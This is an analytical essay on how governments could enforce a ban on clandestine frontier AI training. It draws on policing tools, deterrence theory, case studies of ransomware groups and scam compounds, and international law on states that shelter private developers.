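Companies that want to stay in business usually obey regulators quickly. When Italy's data protection authority moved to block ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy within a day. Regulators have less leverage over a criminal group, which has no licence to lose, and may have less over a billionaire's private company if it has no customers.

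Investigators can also go to the project's suppliers. A utility can disconnect a building in minutes once it has legal authority, and a cloud provider can close an account under its own terms of service. But a determined customer can switch to another supplier. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 at about a day's notice, and Parler was back online with another host five weeks later. Training software regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model, so a developer who lost power would lose only the work done since the last save. Cutting off new chips would not affect a training run that already had enough.

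Scher and colleagues suggest building remote deactivation into chips so that the treaty's Executive Council could disable any chip whose use it couldn't verify. Chips hidden before the ban would not have this feature.

### Raids, arrests and frozen money

Seizing the chips is more reliable than switching them off. Police normally need a warrant, which a judge can issue within hours if the evidence is good. If the project is spread over many sites, police have to search them all at once, before staff at one can warn the others. They have done this on a large scale. In June 2021, after the FBI had secretly run an encrypted phone service for criminals, about 9,000 officers in 16 countries searched more than 700 places and arrested over 800 people. The large network in Rahman's simulation has 625 sites, fewer than police searched in that operation.

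Foreign inspectors would be slower than local police. Under the MIRI draft, a country has 24 hours to admit them after the Executive Council calls for an inspection. Officials may watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles that leave, but the draft does not mention cutting the internet connection. At one gigabit a second, someone could send out a model the size of Kimi K3 in about three hours. Local police should therefore arrive first, without warning, and start by disconnecting the network.

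Arresting the engineers would take a day and can end a project, even if some chips stay hidden and the trial takes years. The government must first have made forbidden training a crime, and the draft requires members to set penalties severe enough to deter it. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

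Sanctions authorities can freeze a person's accounts on the day they sanction that person. A government usually has to win in court to keep the money, as the United States is still trying to do with Prince Group's bitcoins. A freeze would hurt a billionaire and might soon leave a company unable to pay its staff, but it would not interrupt a training run that somebody had already paid for.

Extradition is the slowest tool. It usually requires a treaty, and the conduct normally has to be a crime in both countries. In January 2012, American authorities shut down the file-sharing site Megaupload, and New Zealand police arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom. The site went offline at once, but Dotcom could afford to fight extradition for more than 12 years, and New Zealand's justice minister did not sign the order until August 2024.

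Governments can also attack the equipment through its network. Since 2021, Australian police have been able to get a warrant to alter or delete data to frustrate a serious crime. Hacking into a well-defended cluster might take months, and it might be impossible if the cluster has no outside connection. Police who can enter the building have little need to hack the computers, so hacking is mainly useful when they have found the project online but don't know its address.

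The ratings in the table are judgements and assume that the host state cooperates.

| Tool | Legal basis | Speed | Company | Wealthy individual | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to stop, loss of licence | law allowing action before a trial | hours to days | strong | moderate | weak |
| Cutting off power, cloud or chips | regulator's order or supplier's contract | minutes to days | strong if it rents | moderate | moderate |
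| Search and seizure | warrant | hours to days | strong | strong | strong |
| Prosecution | criminal ban on the training | arrest in days, trial in years | strong against staff | strong | moderate, since members already risk prison |
| Asset freeze and forfeiture | sanctions law, then a court | freeze in a day, forfeiture in years | strong | strong | weak if the money is hidden |
| Extradition | treaty and matching offences | months to over ten years | moderate | weak | weak unless members travel |
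| Cyber disruption | special warrant | months to prepare, minutes to carry out | rarely needed | useful if the site is unknown | useful if the site is unknown |

### Would the threat of these tools deter anyone?

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which makes people afraid of what will happen afterwards, from deterrence by denial, which convinces them that they will fail. A developer who weighs up the risks should go ahead only if

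(1 − d) × V > C + p × F,

where V is what the finished model is worth to them, C is the cost of the project, d is the chance that the authorities stop it in time, p is the chance of punishment and F is how much the punishment would cost them. Suppose V is $500 million, C is $30 million, p is 20% and F is $1 billion. The right-hand side is then $230 million, and the developer goes ahead if nobody is likely to stop the run. A government could deter them by raising F to more than $2.35 billion, or by raising d above 54%.

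Neither change would deter someone who would accept any consequence to get the model. A raid before the run finished would still stop that person, but a prison sentence afterwards would not undo the model. Stopping the run is therefore more useful than punishment against the most committed developers.

Research on ordinary crime also favours making detection more certain over making punishment harsher. A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of being caught deters crime, but that there is little evidence that lengthening already long sentences does. After a terrorist attack in 1994, the government posted police outside Jewish institutions in Buenos Aires. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car thefts on those blocks fell by about 75%, with no appreciable effect one or two blocks away.

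Harsher sentences deter some crime. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that California's "three strikes" law, which threatened repeat offenders with 25 years to life, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by 17–20%. This evidence is about thieves and violent offenders, and engineers who plan a crime for months may think harder about the sentence.

Fines are a poor deterrent for a company set up for one project, which may have no assets left to seize. In larger companies, shareholders pay the fine, while the managers who decided to run the project may pay nothing. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which companies settled American criminal cases without a conviction. Prosecutors charged individual employees in only about a third of those cases.

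There is little direct evidence that personal liability works better than fining the company. American antitrust prosecutors have described price-fixing cartels that stayed out of the United States because their executives feared prison, but prosecutors have an interest in believing this. A 2014 review led by the criminologist Sally Simpson found little sign that punishment alone deters corporate crime, and found better results when governments combined several measures. The case for making executives personally liable for forbidden training therefore rests mostly on the reasoning that a company can budget for a fine, but its chief executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to someone else.

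### Threats designed for states

The best-known deterrence proposal for advanced AI is aimed at states rather than companies, individuals or criminal groups. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a situation in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might disrupt training with a cyberattack or, in the extreme, bomb the data centre. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first.

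For this to work, each state must be able to see its rivals' projects, tell those rivals what would provoke an attack and believe that they have something to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend clear steps of escalation, more openness about data centres and building them far from cities.

Few of the conditions for deterrence by threat hold for a private group. A state can't threaten a project it hasn't found, and once it finds one in a cooperating country, the police can act without any need for a threat. A hidden group also has no embassy through which to receive a warning, and its members may care less about survival than a government does. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence by denial, instead of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), against what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They would keep chips and model parameters away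 from these actors.

### What happened after the LockBit raid

LockBit rented ransomware to "affiliates", who used it to lock victims' files and demand payment to unlock them. The UK government said LockBit was responsible for 25% of the world's ransomware attacks in the year before police acted against it.

In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners took over the system that LockBit's affiliates used to build attacks and the website where the group published stolen data. They also obtained its source code and information on 194 affiliates. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *The LockBit takedown* lists 34 servers and 14,000 accounts taken down, more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts frozen and three arrests in Poland and Ukraine. In May, Britain, the United States and Australia named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as the group's leader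 and imposed sanctions on him. The United States also indicted him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

The raid's immediate effect was large. Average monthly LockBit attacks in Britain fell by 73%, and the number of active affiliates fell to 69, according to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. The agency was assessing its own operation, but outside counts also showed a steep drop. Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* recorded 154 claimed victims between late February and mid-May, compared with 268 in the same period of 2023. At least 48 of the 154 were repeats from before the raid, so the real fall was at least 60%. NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse* (2024) counted only 11 LockBit attacks in June 2024.

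LockBit announced its return in September 2025 with a new version of its software, according to Check Point, a security company. VPNCentral's *Ransomware Market Consolidates Around Qilin, LockBit 5.0, The Gentlemen, and Hyflock* reports that LockBit listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest total of any group. Intel 471 had counted 145 victims in the seven weeks before the raid, equivalent to about 266 a quarter. LockBit had therefore returned to about 60% of its earlier rate within two years. This comparison is rough because it combines two sources and LockBit has padded its lists before.

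Other criminals took the place of the ransomware groups that police disrupted. The number of active groups rose from 51 in early 2024 to 85 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*. The total number of victims grew by 5.3% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, excluding one group whose mass attack distorted the 2025 figures. *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* concludes that police operations had little long-term effect on the total.

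A clandestine AI developer would find it harder to recover than LockBit did. LockBit's main assets were software and contacts, which it could rebuild cheaply. A developer that lost the 34-site network would have to buy another $31 million of chips from suppliers now looking out for it. Far fewer rivals would also be ready to take its place. But if someone had kept a copy of the finished model, the developer would be in much the same position as LockBit.

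Investigators would also have less time than they had with LockBit. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation, opened its LockBit case in April 2022, and the raid came 22 months later. Police often wait like this to identify everyone involved. If they waited that long after discovering a secret training run, it would probably finish before they acted.

### Lawful force and the MIRI draft

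The MIRI draft covers cases where ordinary policing fails. If there is credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is trying to build superintelligence, members may take "protective actions". Except in emergencies, they should first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

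A country that uses force against a project must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to occupy territory or change a government, and the Executive Council reviews whether the force was necessary and proportionate. That review would hardly restrain the United States or China, since each could veto a finding against itself. If a private group is in a country that enforces the ban, a police raid would make nearly all of this unnecessary, so the stronger measures matter mainly when the host country refuses to act.

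In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) defends the use of state force but rejects private violence against AI companies. He wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He argues that attacking one executive or data centre would achieve nothing because other companies would buy the same chips and hire the same researchers, and that only a rule that applies everywhere could stop them. He wants the force behind that rule to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", so that people know what is forbidden and can stay safe by not doing it.

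This fits the evidence on deterrence fairly well, because a threat works best when people understand it and expect the state to carry it out. It is less useful against a group that understands the threat but does not expect to be found.

### Would a ban need a police state?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that a ban would need more intrusive policing the longer it lasted. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computation, he suggests that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Even if a ban made hardware 11 times as expensive, that trend would cancel the increase in seven to ten years.

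Training methods improve faster still, often through small experiments and published ideas. Barnett argues that governments could stop this only by policing what people normally regard as free speech. He concludes that a global police state may be the only way to sustain a ban for more than a few decades, though he calls this uncertain. He cites a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone must wear a device with cameras and microphones around their neck. Barnett also fears that the habits of such a regime would outlast the ban.

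Other critics regard permanent global tyranny as itself an existential catastrophe, and so not worth accepting to avoid another. They also expect a ban to push research into illegal laboratories whose operators would care less about safety than the companies they replaced.

Yudkowsky replies that people made similar predictions about nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, when some thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them. Governments greatly slowed their spread without one. He says that, for almost everyone, a ban on building a superintelligence with smuggled chips would add very little to the list of things they must not do. The precedent is encouraging about cooperation between states but less so about small groups, because making a bomb still takes rare material and large facilities, while the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps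 falling.

The MIRI draft would restrict research into better chips and training methods. This would slow the trends that worry Barnett, but it comes closer to policing speech than any other part of the draft. Scher and colleagues cite an American precedent, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain nuclear information secret by default, even if a private citizen produced it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

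Policing would be more intrusive if the state had to watch more people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, while millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. A government could keep track of the researchers through employers and interviews, but watching everyone with basic knowledge would require mass surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarianism, but think the risk is greater on the current path.

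Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP when a ban begins. If restrictions on research limit the fall in that requirement to twofold a year, it will be nearly seven years before 16 H100s can train such a model in a two-year run, and almost 11 before a single H100 can. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the waits shrink to about two and a half years and four years. Until then, governments could concentrate on chip makers, dealers, data centres and known experts, as they already do with other dangerous goods. Barnett's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban meant to last several decades than against a ten-year ban.

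For generations, governments have banned drugs that people can make at home. Many have done so without becoming police states, but none has stopped the drugs completely. They can tolerate that failure, but a government that believed one forbidden model could kill everyone would need to stop every such model. It would be under pressure to search more homes each time the hardware needed for one shrank.

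## What changes when a state shelters the developer or looks away?

Police can raid a secret project only if their government wants it found. If it doesn't, nobody asks the utilities for their customer lists, and an official who receives an inspection request may warn the developer. Some governments would stop the project if they could, while others might be paying for it, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which is which.

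### From states that can't act to states that give the orders

Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, proposed asking which government to hold responsible for cyber attacks from its territory or by its citizens. Investigators often concentrate instead on identifying the attacker's machines, which rarely works. His scale has ten grades, starting with states that forbid attacks and help to stop them, then states that forbid attacks but lack the means to stop them. Next are states that ignore, encourage, help to shape, coordinate or order attacks. At the far end, the state's own staff take part.

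Byman (2005), in *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, studied governments near the middle of this range. A passive sponsor gives a terrorist group no direct help but knowingly lets it raise money, recruit or shelter in the country. Byman includes governments that have chosen not to build the capacity to stop a group, but not those that try and fail. Before September 2001, for example, Saudi Arabia did not supervise its charities, and it often lacked basic financial data because it didn't tax its citizens. Under a frontier ban, a country that hosted data centres but never recorded who used them would be in a similar position.

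The table applies these ideas to a clandestine developer.

| Grade | What the host state does | Effect on detection | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapacity | wants to stop the project but can't | records are missing or unreliable | send money, equipment and inspectors |
| Neglect | never looks | utilities have records that nobody requests | embarrass it, offer help, threaten modest penalties |
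| Tolerance | knows and does nothing | requests go unanswered, and officials may warn suspects | make tolerance cost more than it brings in |
| Direction | sets tasks for the project or shares in the result | the state hides the project as it would its own | treat it as a state project |

Byman found that governments usually tolerate a terrorist group because it has sympathisers at home, it seems harmless to the host country, and ignoring it has few consequences. American pressure after the attacks of September 2001 made Saudi Arabia somewhat stricter, but its main crackdown began only after bombers killed 34 people inside the kingdom in May 2003.

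Coercing a passive sponsor is difficult because it is often an ally in other matters, and force can backfire. American missile strikes on Afghanistan in 1998 made the Taliban more determined to protect Osama bin Laden. Byman recommends starting with public embarrassment, then travel bans and other limited penalties. Embarrassment worked on Saudi Arabia and on the United States, which had been letting supporters of the Irish Republican Army raise money there. It did not work on Pakistan, which changed course only when its economy and its rivalry with India were at stake.

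An Atlantic Council brief on neutrality in cyberspace suggests judging how much blame a state deserves by how severe, obvious and easy to stop the attack is, and how long it lasts. By these criteria, a government would have little excuse for a 10-megawatt data centre that kept training for months after a formal warning. It could much more plausibly say that it had not noticed 16 chips in a rented office.

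### Russia and its ransomware groups

Russia has long tolerated ransomware groups that leave Russia and other former Soviet states alone. Some ransomware checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if it finds Russian. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) reports that operators now also forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence on such groups, describes a "managed market" in which protection depends on a group's usefulness to the state.

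Some of the best evidence comes from Conti, once among the world's most active ransomware groups. In February 2022 it declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and within days someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal messages. One member, "Professor", had provided a list for Russian military intelligence to review. He also had contacts in the foreign intelligence service who wanted information about COVID-19. It is unclear whether he was their informant or was bribing them for protection. Conti supposedly also targeted Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, for the FSB, Russia's security service. Recorded Future calls this evidence anecdotal. If it is accurate, some members took orders from the state while others benefited from its tolerance.

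The arrests of REvil members show that foreign pressure could lead a state to act against a criminal group. In July 2021, REvil attacked up to 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya, and President Biden urged President Putin to act. In January 2022, the FSB announced that it had detained 14 people and searched 25 addresses, citing an appeal from American authorities, according to Red Hot Cyber. The FSB had probably known about some of them for a while. According to DataBreaches' *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024), one person involved with the group had earlier described being questioned by the FSB for two hours and released.

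Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks after the arrests, and its cooperation with the United States collapsed. Eight suspects remained in custody. Four received prison sentences of four and a half to six years in October 2024, according to SecurityWeek. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released immediately for time served. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) reports that their case concerned stolen payment data, not REvil's ransomware attacks. REvil disappeared, but other groups continued.

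Russia moved faster against Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange that laundered money for criminals. About a week after American and European authorities seized its servers in September 2024, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests. Recorded Future thinks the investigators had been watching Cryptex for some time and acted when foreign pressure made it a burden. A money launderer was expendable, but Conti's leaders could provide intelligence, and a developer with a powerful AI model would have even more to offer.

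This kind of protection is the state's to grant, and the state may punish officials who sell it privately. After Russia jailed a security officer for taking bribes from cybercriminals, the Atlantic Council's *Take the bribe but watch your back* (2024) argued that the Kremlin was defending its own protection racket and did not want to end cybercrime.

Foreign police can't raid offices in Russia, so they go after what the criminals keep or do elsewhere. *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the FBI targets ransomware groups' computing tools, some of which are outside Russia. The indictment concerned Media Land, which allegedly rents servers to hackers from a corporate office in St Petersburg. In 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned those behind it, but eight months later an FBI official said they were probably still shielding criminals.

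Police can also wait to arrest suspects until they travel abroad. Between June and September 2026, the United States extradited three Russians accused of cybercrime, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). But Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* describes such arrests as relatively rare and its hacker as apparently careless.

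Former Conti members living in Ukraine had no state protection. In November 2026, police there announced that they had searched 66 places at once and detained four leading members of a ransomware group that included Conti veterans, according to Help Net Security's *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million* (2026). The investigation had taken more than two years, even with a government willing to pursue the group.

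Foreign police would have fewer chances to act against a sheltered AI developer than against these groups, since the developer needs no servers or victims abroad and its engineers can stay in the country until the training run ends.

### Scam compounds in Myanmar and Cambodia

Scam compounds like those that Prince Group allegedly ran in Cambodia have also flourished in Myanmar. In Kokang, on the Chinese border, a few families protected the compounds and commanded a militia allied with Myanmar's army. China pressed the army to close them in 2023, with limited results. That October, a coalition of rebel groups attacked the area, naming the scam centres as one of their reasons. Many analysts believe China let the offensive go ahead. China's police said Myanmar had handed over about 41,000 suspects in 2023. The rebels captured Kokang's main town in January 2024. In January 2026, China executed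 11 people connected with one of the families.

This largely ended the industry in Kokang, but many operators moved to Cambodia or to Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand, where another militia, nominally under the army, rented out land and provided guards. In January 2025, criminals lured a Chinese actor to Thailand and took him to Myawaddy, which frightened Chinese tourists away from Thailand. The next month, Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet access to the area. Militias released about 7,000 workers, but the compounds switched to diesel generators and Starlink internet, and within months satellite images showed new buildings going up. Myanmar's army raided the best-known site, KK Park, in October 2025 and later demolished many of its buildings. SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres.

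A 10-megawatt data centre's power supply would be harder to replace than that of a building full of laptops. But outsiders who cut off a site's power from across a border can't see what is stored there or stop its operators from buying fuel elsewhere.

In June 2025, Amnesty International identified 53 compounds in Cambodia, found that many had kept operating after the police intervened, and accused the government of acquiescence. Cambodia then came under foreign pressure. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Group, South Korea protested after criminals tortured one of its students to death, and China wanted the group's chairman. After Cambodia handed him over in January 2026, thousands of workers left the compounds, and journalists in the port of Sihanoukville saw people leaving with their luggage before the police arrived. By February, the government said it had closed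 nearly 200 sites.

Nobody knows how many of those workers started again elsewhere. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had warned in April 2025 that crackdowns were pushing the industry into more remote parts of Southeast Asia and into Africa, South America and the Pacific.

None of these hosts acted against the whole industry until tolerating it brought pressure from a powerful neighbour or partner. They also acted slowly compared with the time a training run takes. The FSB took about six months to act on REvil after Biden's appeal, and Myanmar's army took eight months to raid KK Park after Thailand cut the power. A developer with a thousand H100s could have exceeded the MIRI draft's limit well within either period. Chips would be harder to move than scam workers, but a developer warned of a raid could leave the chips behind and take the unfinished model.

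### When is a state legally responsible?

Private conduct does not normally count as an act of the state where it happens. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for what people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible by later accepting private conduct as its own.

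Courts have interpreted "control" narrowly. In 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for all their abuses. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the ICJ kept its stricter one in 2007.

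Under the stricter test, a government could sell a developer cheap electricity, admit its engineers and ignore every complaint without becoming legally responsible for the training itself. Canada, in a legal statement published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, distinguishes between technically identifying the perpetrator, proving a state's legal responsibility and publicly accusing that state. According to The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions First VPN Service and Malware Cryptor Seller Over Ransomware Support* (2026), the European Union accused actors operating under Russia's "instructions, direction or control" of malicious activities in July 2026. The wording follows Article 8, but a press statement doesn't have to meet a court's standard of proof.

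A state can still break a duty of its own by letting private people act. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania watched the channel so closely that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge, and Albania had warned no one. The court said that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate other states' rights.

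The judges also explained how a victim could prove what Albania knew. A state's control of its territory doesn't prove knowledge by itself, but it can keep foreigners from collecting direct evidence, so courts may rely more freely on inference. A court could apply the same reasoning to a secret data centre and infer that a government knew what was there if it had licensed the site, connected it to the grid and posted guards outside.

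The court also ruled that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sending minesweepers into Albanian waters without permission, partly to collect evidence. Albania did not settle the compensation until the 1990s.

The Corfu Channel rule leaves a serious gap for AI, because training a model does not obviously violate another state's rights, even if the model could later cause harm. States also have a duty to take reasonable care to prevent serious cross-border damage, and lawyers could argue that this covers dangerous training. But no court has tested that argument, and some governments doubt that a binding duty of care applies to cyber operations at all. A treaty would settle the question only for the countries that joined it.

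### Resolution 1540 and duties to control private people

The UN Security Council faced a similar gap with weapons of mass destruction. In early 2004, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's government said it had not known, and President Musharraf pardoned Khan the day after his confession. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person. Khan had used private companies in several countries, and some of those countries had no laws against what the companies were doing.

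In April 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to refuse to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, make it a crime for them to try, and control the relevant materials and exports. The resolution binds even countries that never signed the weapons treaties, because it was adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the council issue binding orders.

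Resolution 1540 does not cover AI training, but the UN Security Council could adopt a similar resolution that did. Any of the five permanent members could veto it. When the council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, some countries objected that 15 governments were making law for the whole world. Compliance with that resolution has been uneven. A committee collects national reports and arranges help, but it cannot punish a country that passes a law and never enforces it.

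The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a more detailed precedent. Each member must prohibit anyone on its territory from doing what the convention prohibits states from doing, and must apply its criminal law to its citizens abroad. It must also declare certain private chemical plants and admit inspectors. A government that has accepted these duties can't excuse itself by saying that a factory is privately owned.

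### Force against an "unwilling or unable" state

The UN Charter forbids states from using force in another country without its consent, unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Some governments also claim a right to attack a non-state group abroad if it threatens them and the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. The United States used this argument in September 2014 when it told the UN why it was bombing the Islamic State in Syria without the Syrian government's agreement.

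Supporters, including Britain, Australia and Turkey, argue that a country under attack can't be expected to wait for a government to act if it shelters the attackers or has lost control of its territory. American law professor Ashley Deeks proposed in 2012 that a state should first seek the host's consent, ask it to deal with the threat and give it reasonable time to do so, unless these steps would be futile or too dangerous.

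Critics reply that the doctrine has no basis in the Charter's text and lets the attacker decide whether the host has done enough. It also exposes weak countries far more than strong ones, since no state would bomb Moscow to stop a ransomware group. Mexico and Brazil are among the governments that have objected, and in 2016 more than 200 international lawyers signed a protest against such uses of self-defence. When Colombia bombed a rebel camp in Ecuador in 2008, the Organization of American States called it a violation of Ecuador's sovereignty.

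Even the supporters' version would be hard to apply to a training run, because it requires an actual or imminent armed attack. A closer precedent is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981. Israel justified the bombing as self-defence against a future weapon, but the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

The MIRI draft's protective actions are meant to apply to any actor, whether or not its country has joined. Members could agree among themselves to accept such measures, but a treaty can't take away an outsider's rights under the UN Charter. The coalition would need the Security Council's authorisation or a convincing claim of self-defence to use force lawfully against a non-member. Sanctions would raise fewer legal problems than force.

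### Why a state might shelter an AI developer

The most worrying host is a government that wants the model and might give a private developer land, power and protection in return for a copy. Using a separate company lets the government deny involvement and recruit engineers who might not want to work for the army. The Hacker News reports that Britain accuses a Russian military intelligence unit of doing something similar by working with cybercriminals, including a company called Impuls, to recruit hackers from universities.

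Such an arrangement may not stay under private control for long. A government that believed the project could produce a decisive weapon would be unlikely to leave a foreign billionaire in charge. It might install its own officials, then its own managers, and move from tolerating the project to directing it without any announcement. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, argues that states are likely to back attacks by private groups under a much narrower range of conditions than people usually assume. By analogy, investigators shouldn't presume that every hidden cluster has a government behind it.

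Another host might only want the money and prefer not to know what the chips were doing. Denying knowledge of the project can make hosting profitable even when outsiders would punish an open host. In the earlier example of a billionaire's project, a chance of punishment above 60% was enough to deter the host. An open host might face an 80% chance of punishment, but if doubts about what the government knew reduced that to 30%, hosting would pay.

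Some governments would really be unable to check. They might have no engineer who could tell training a model from ordinary use of one, or they might not control the region where the chips were, as in Myawaddy. Threatening these governments would achieve little, but countries that had joined a ban could offer them inspectors and equipment. A government that refused this help could no longer claim that it was unable to check.

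A ransomware group can promise to spare the country that shelters it, and Russia has been able to rely on that promise fairly well. The developer of a superintelligence could not credibly promise the same, because the danger would come from a system it might not control. A government that understood this would have its own reasons to stop the project. But Saudi Arabia regarded al-Qaeda as a manageable nuisance until the group attacked it, and a government that made the same mistake about a superintelligence might have no time to correct it.

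Party states could also use permissive countries to cheat. MIRI warns that a party could secretly move its research to an unmonitored country while appearing to comply at home. A company that relocated there lawfully, or seemed to, would provide convenient cover. Other parties would then have to work out whether the company had escaped its government's control or was working for that government.

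### Treaty duties that would make denial harder

Byman suggested an international convention to spell out what states must do against terrorism on their territory, with a presumption that governments should do all they can. For a frontier ban, the first such duty would be to know where the chips are. If every member had to keep a register and compare it with import and electricity records, a large undeclared cluster would be evidence that the government had failed in its duty, regardless of what it knew about the training. The treaty could also presume that the government knew about the cluster unless it could show that it had searched properly. That would be unfair for a few dozen chips, so the presumption could apply only above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 H100s.

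A second duty would be to answer requests quickly. Under the ship-boarding agreements with Liberia, silence for two hours counts as permission. A similar rule for data centres would stop a host state from delaying until the training run had finished. The host state might also have to preserve the site's records from the moment of the request and prosecute any official who warned the suspects.

The host should also have to prosecute the developers or extradite them. Many treaties against terrorism already require this, but a sheltering state can comply by holding a token trial. Under such a rule, Russia's prosecution of REvil members for card fraud would have given the United States little formal ground for complaint. Treaty members could therefore require the host to bring charges for the forbidden training itself and to let foreign observers attend the trial.

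The treaty could reduce the reward for sheltering a project by forbidding governments to receive, use or keep a model trained in violation of the ban. A government that used one would find it harder to deny involvement, and might become responsible for the training under Article 11. But detecting a hidden copy would be much harder than detecting the cluster that produced it.

Finally, a state shouldn't be able to escape these duties by leaving the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a country that withdraws must spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and the remaining members may still act against it if it then races towards superintelligence. A government protecting a project would probably refuse to cooperate during those 12 months, but the other members could at least take its refusal as a sign that it was protecting the project deliberately.
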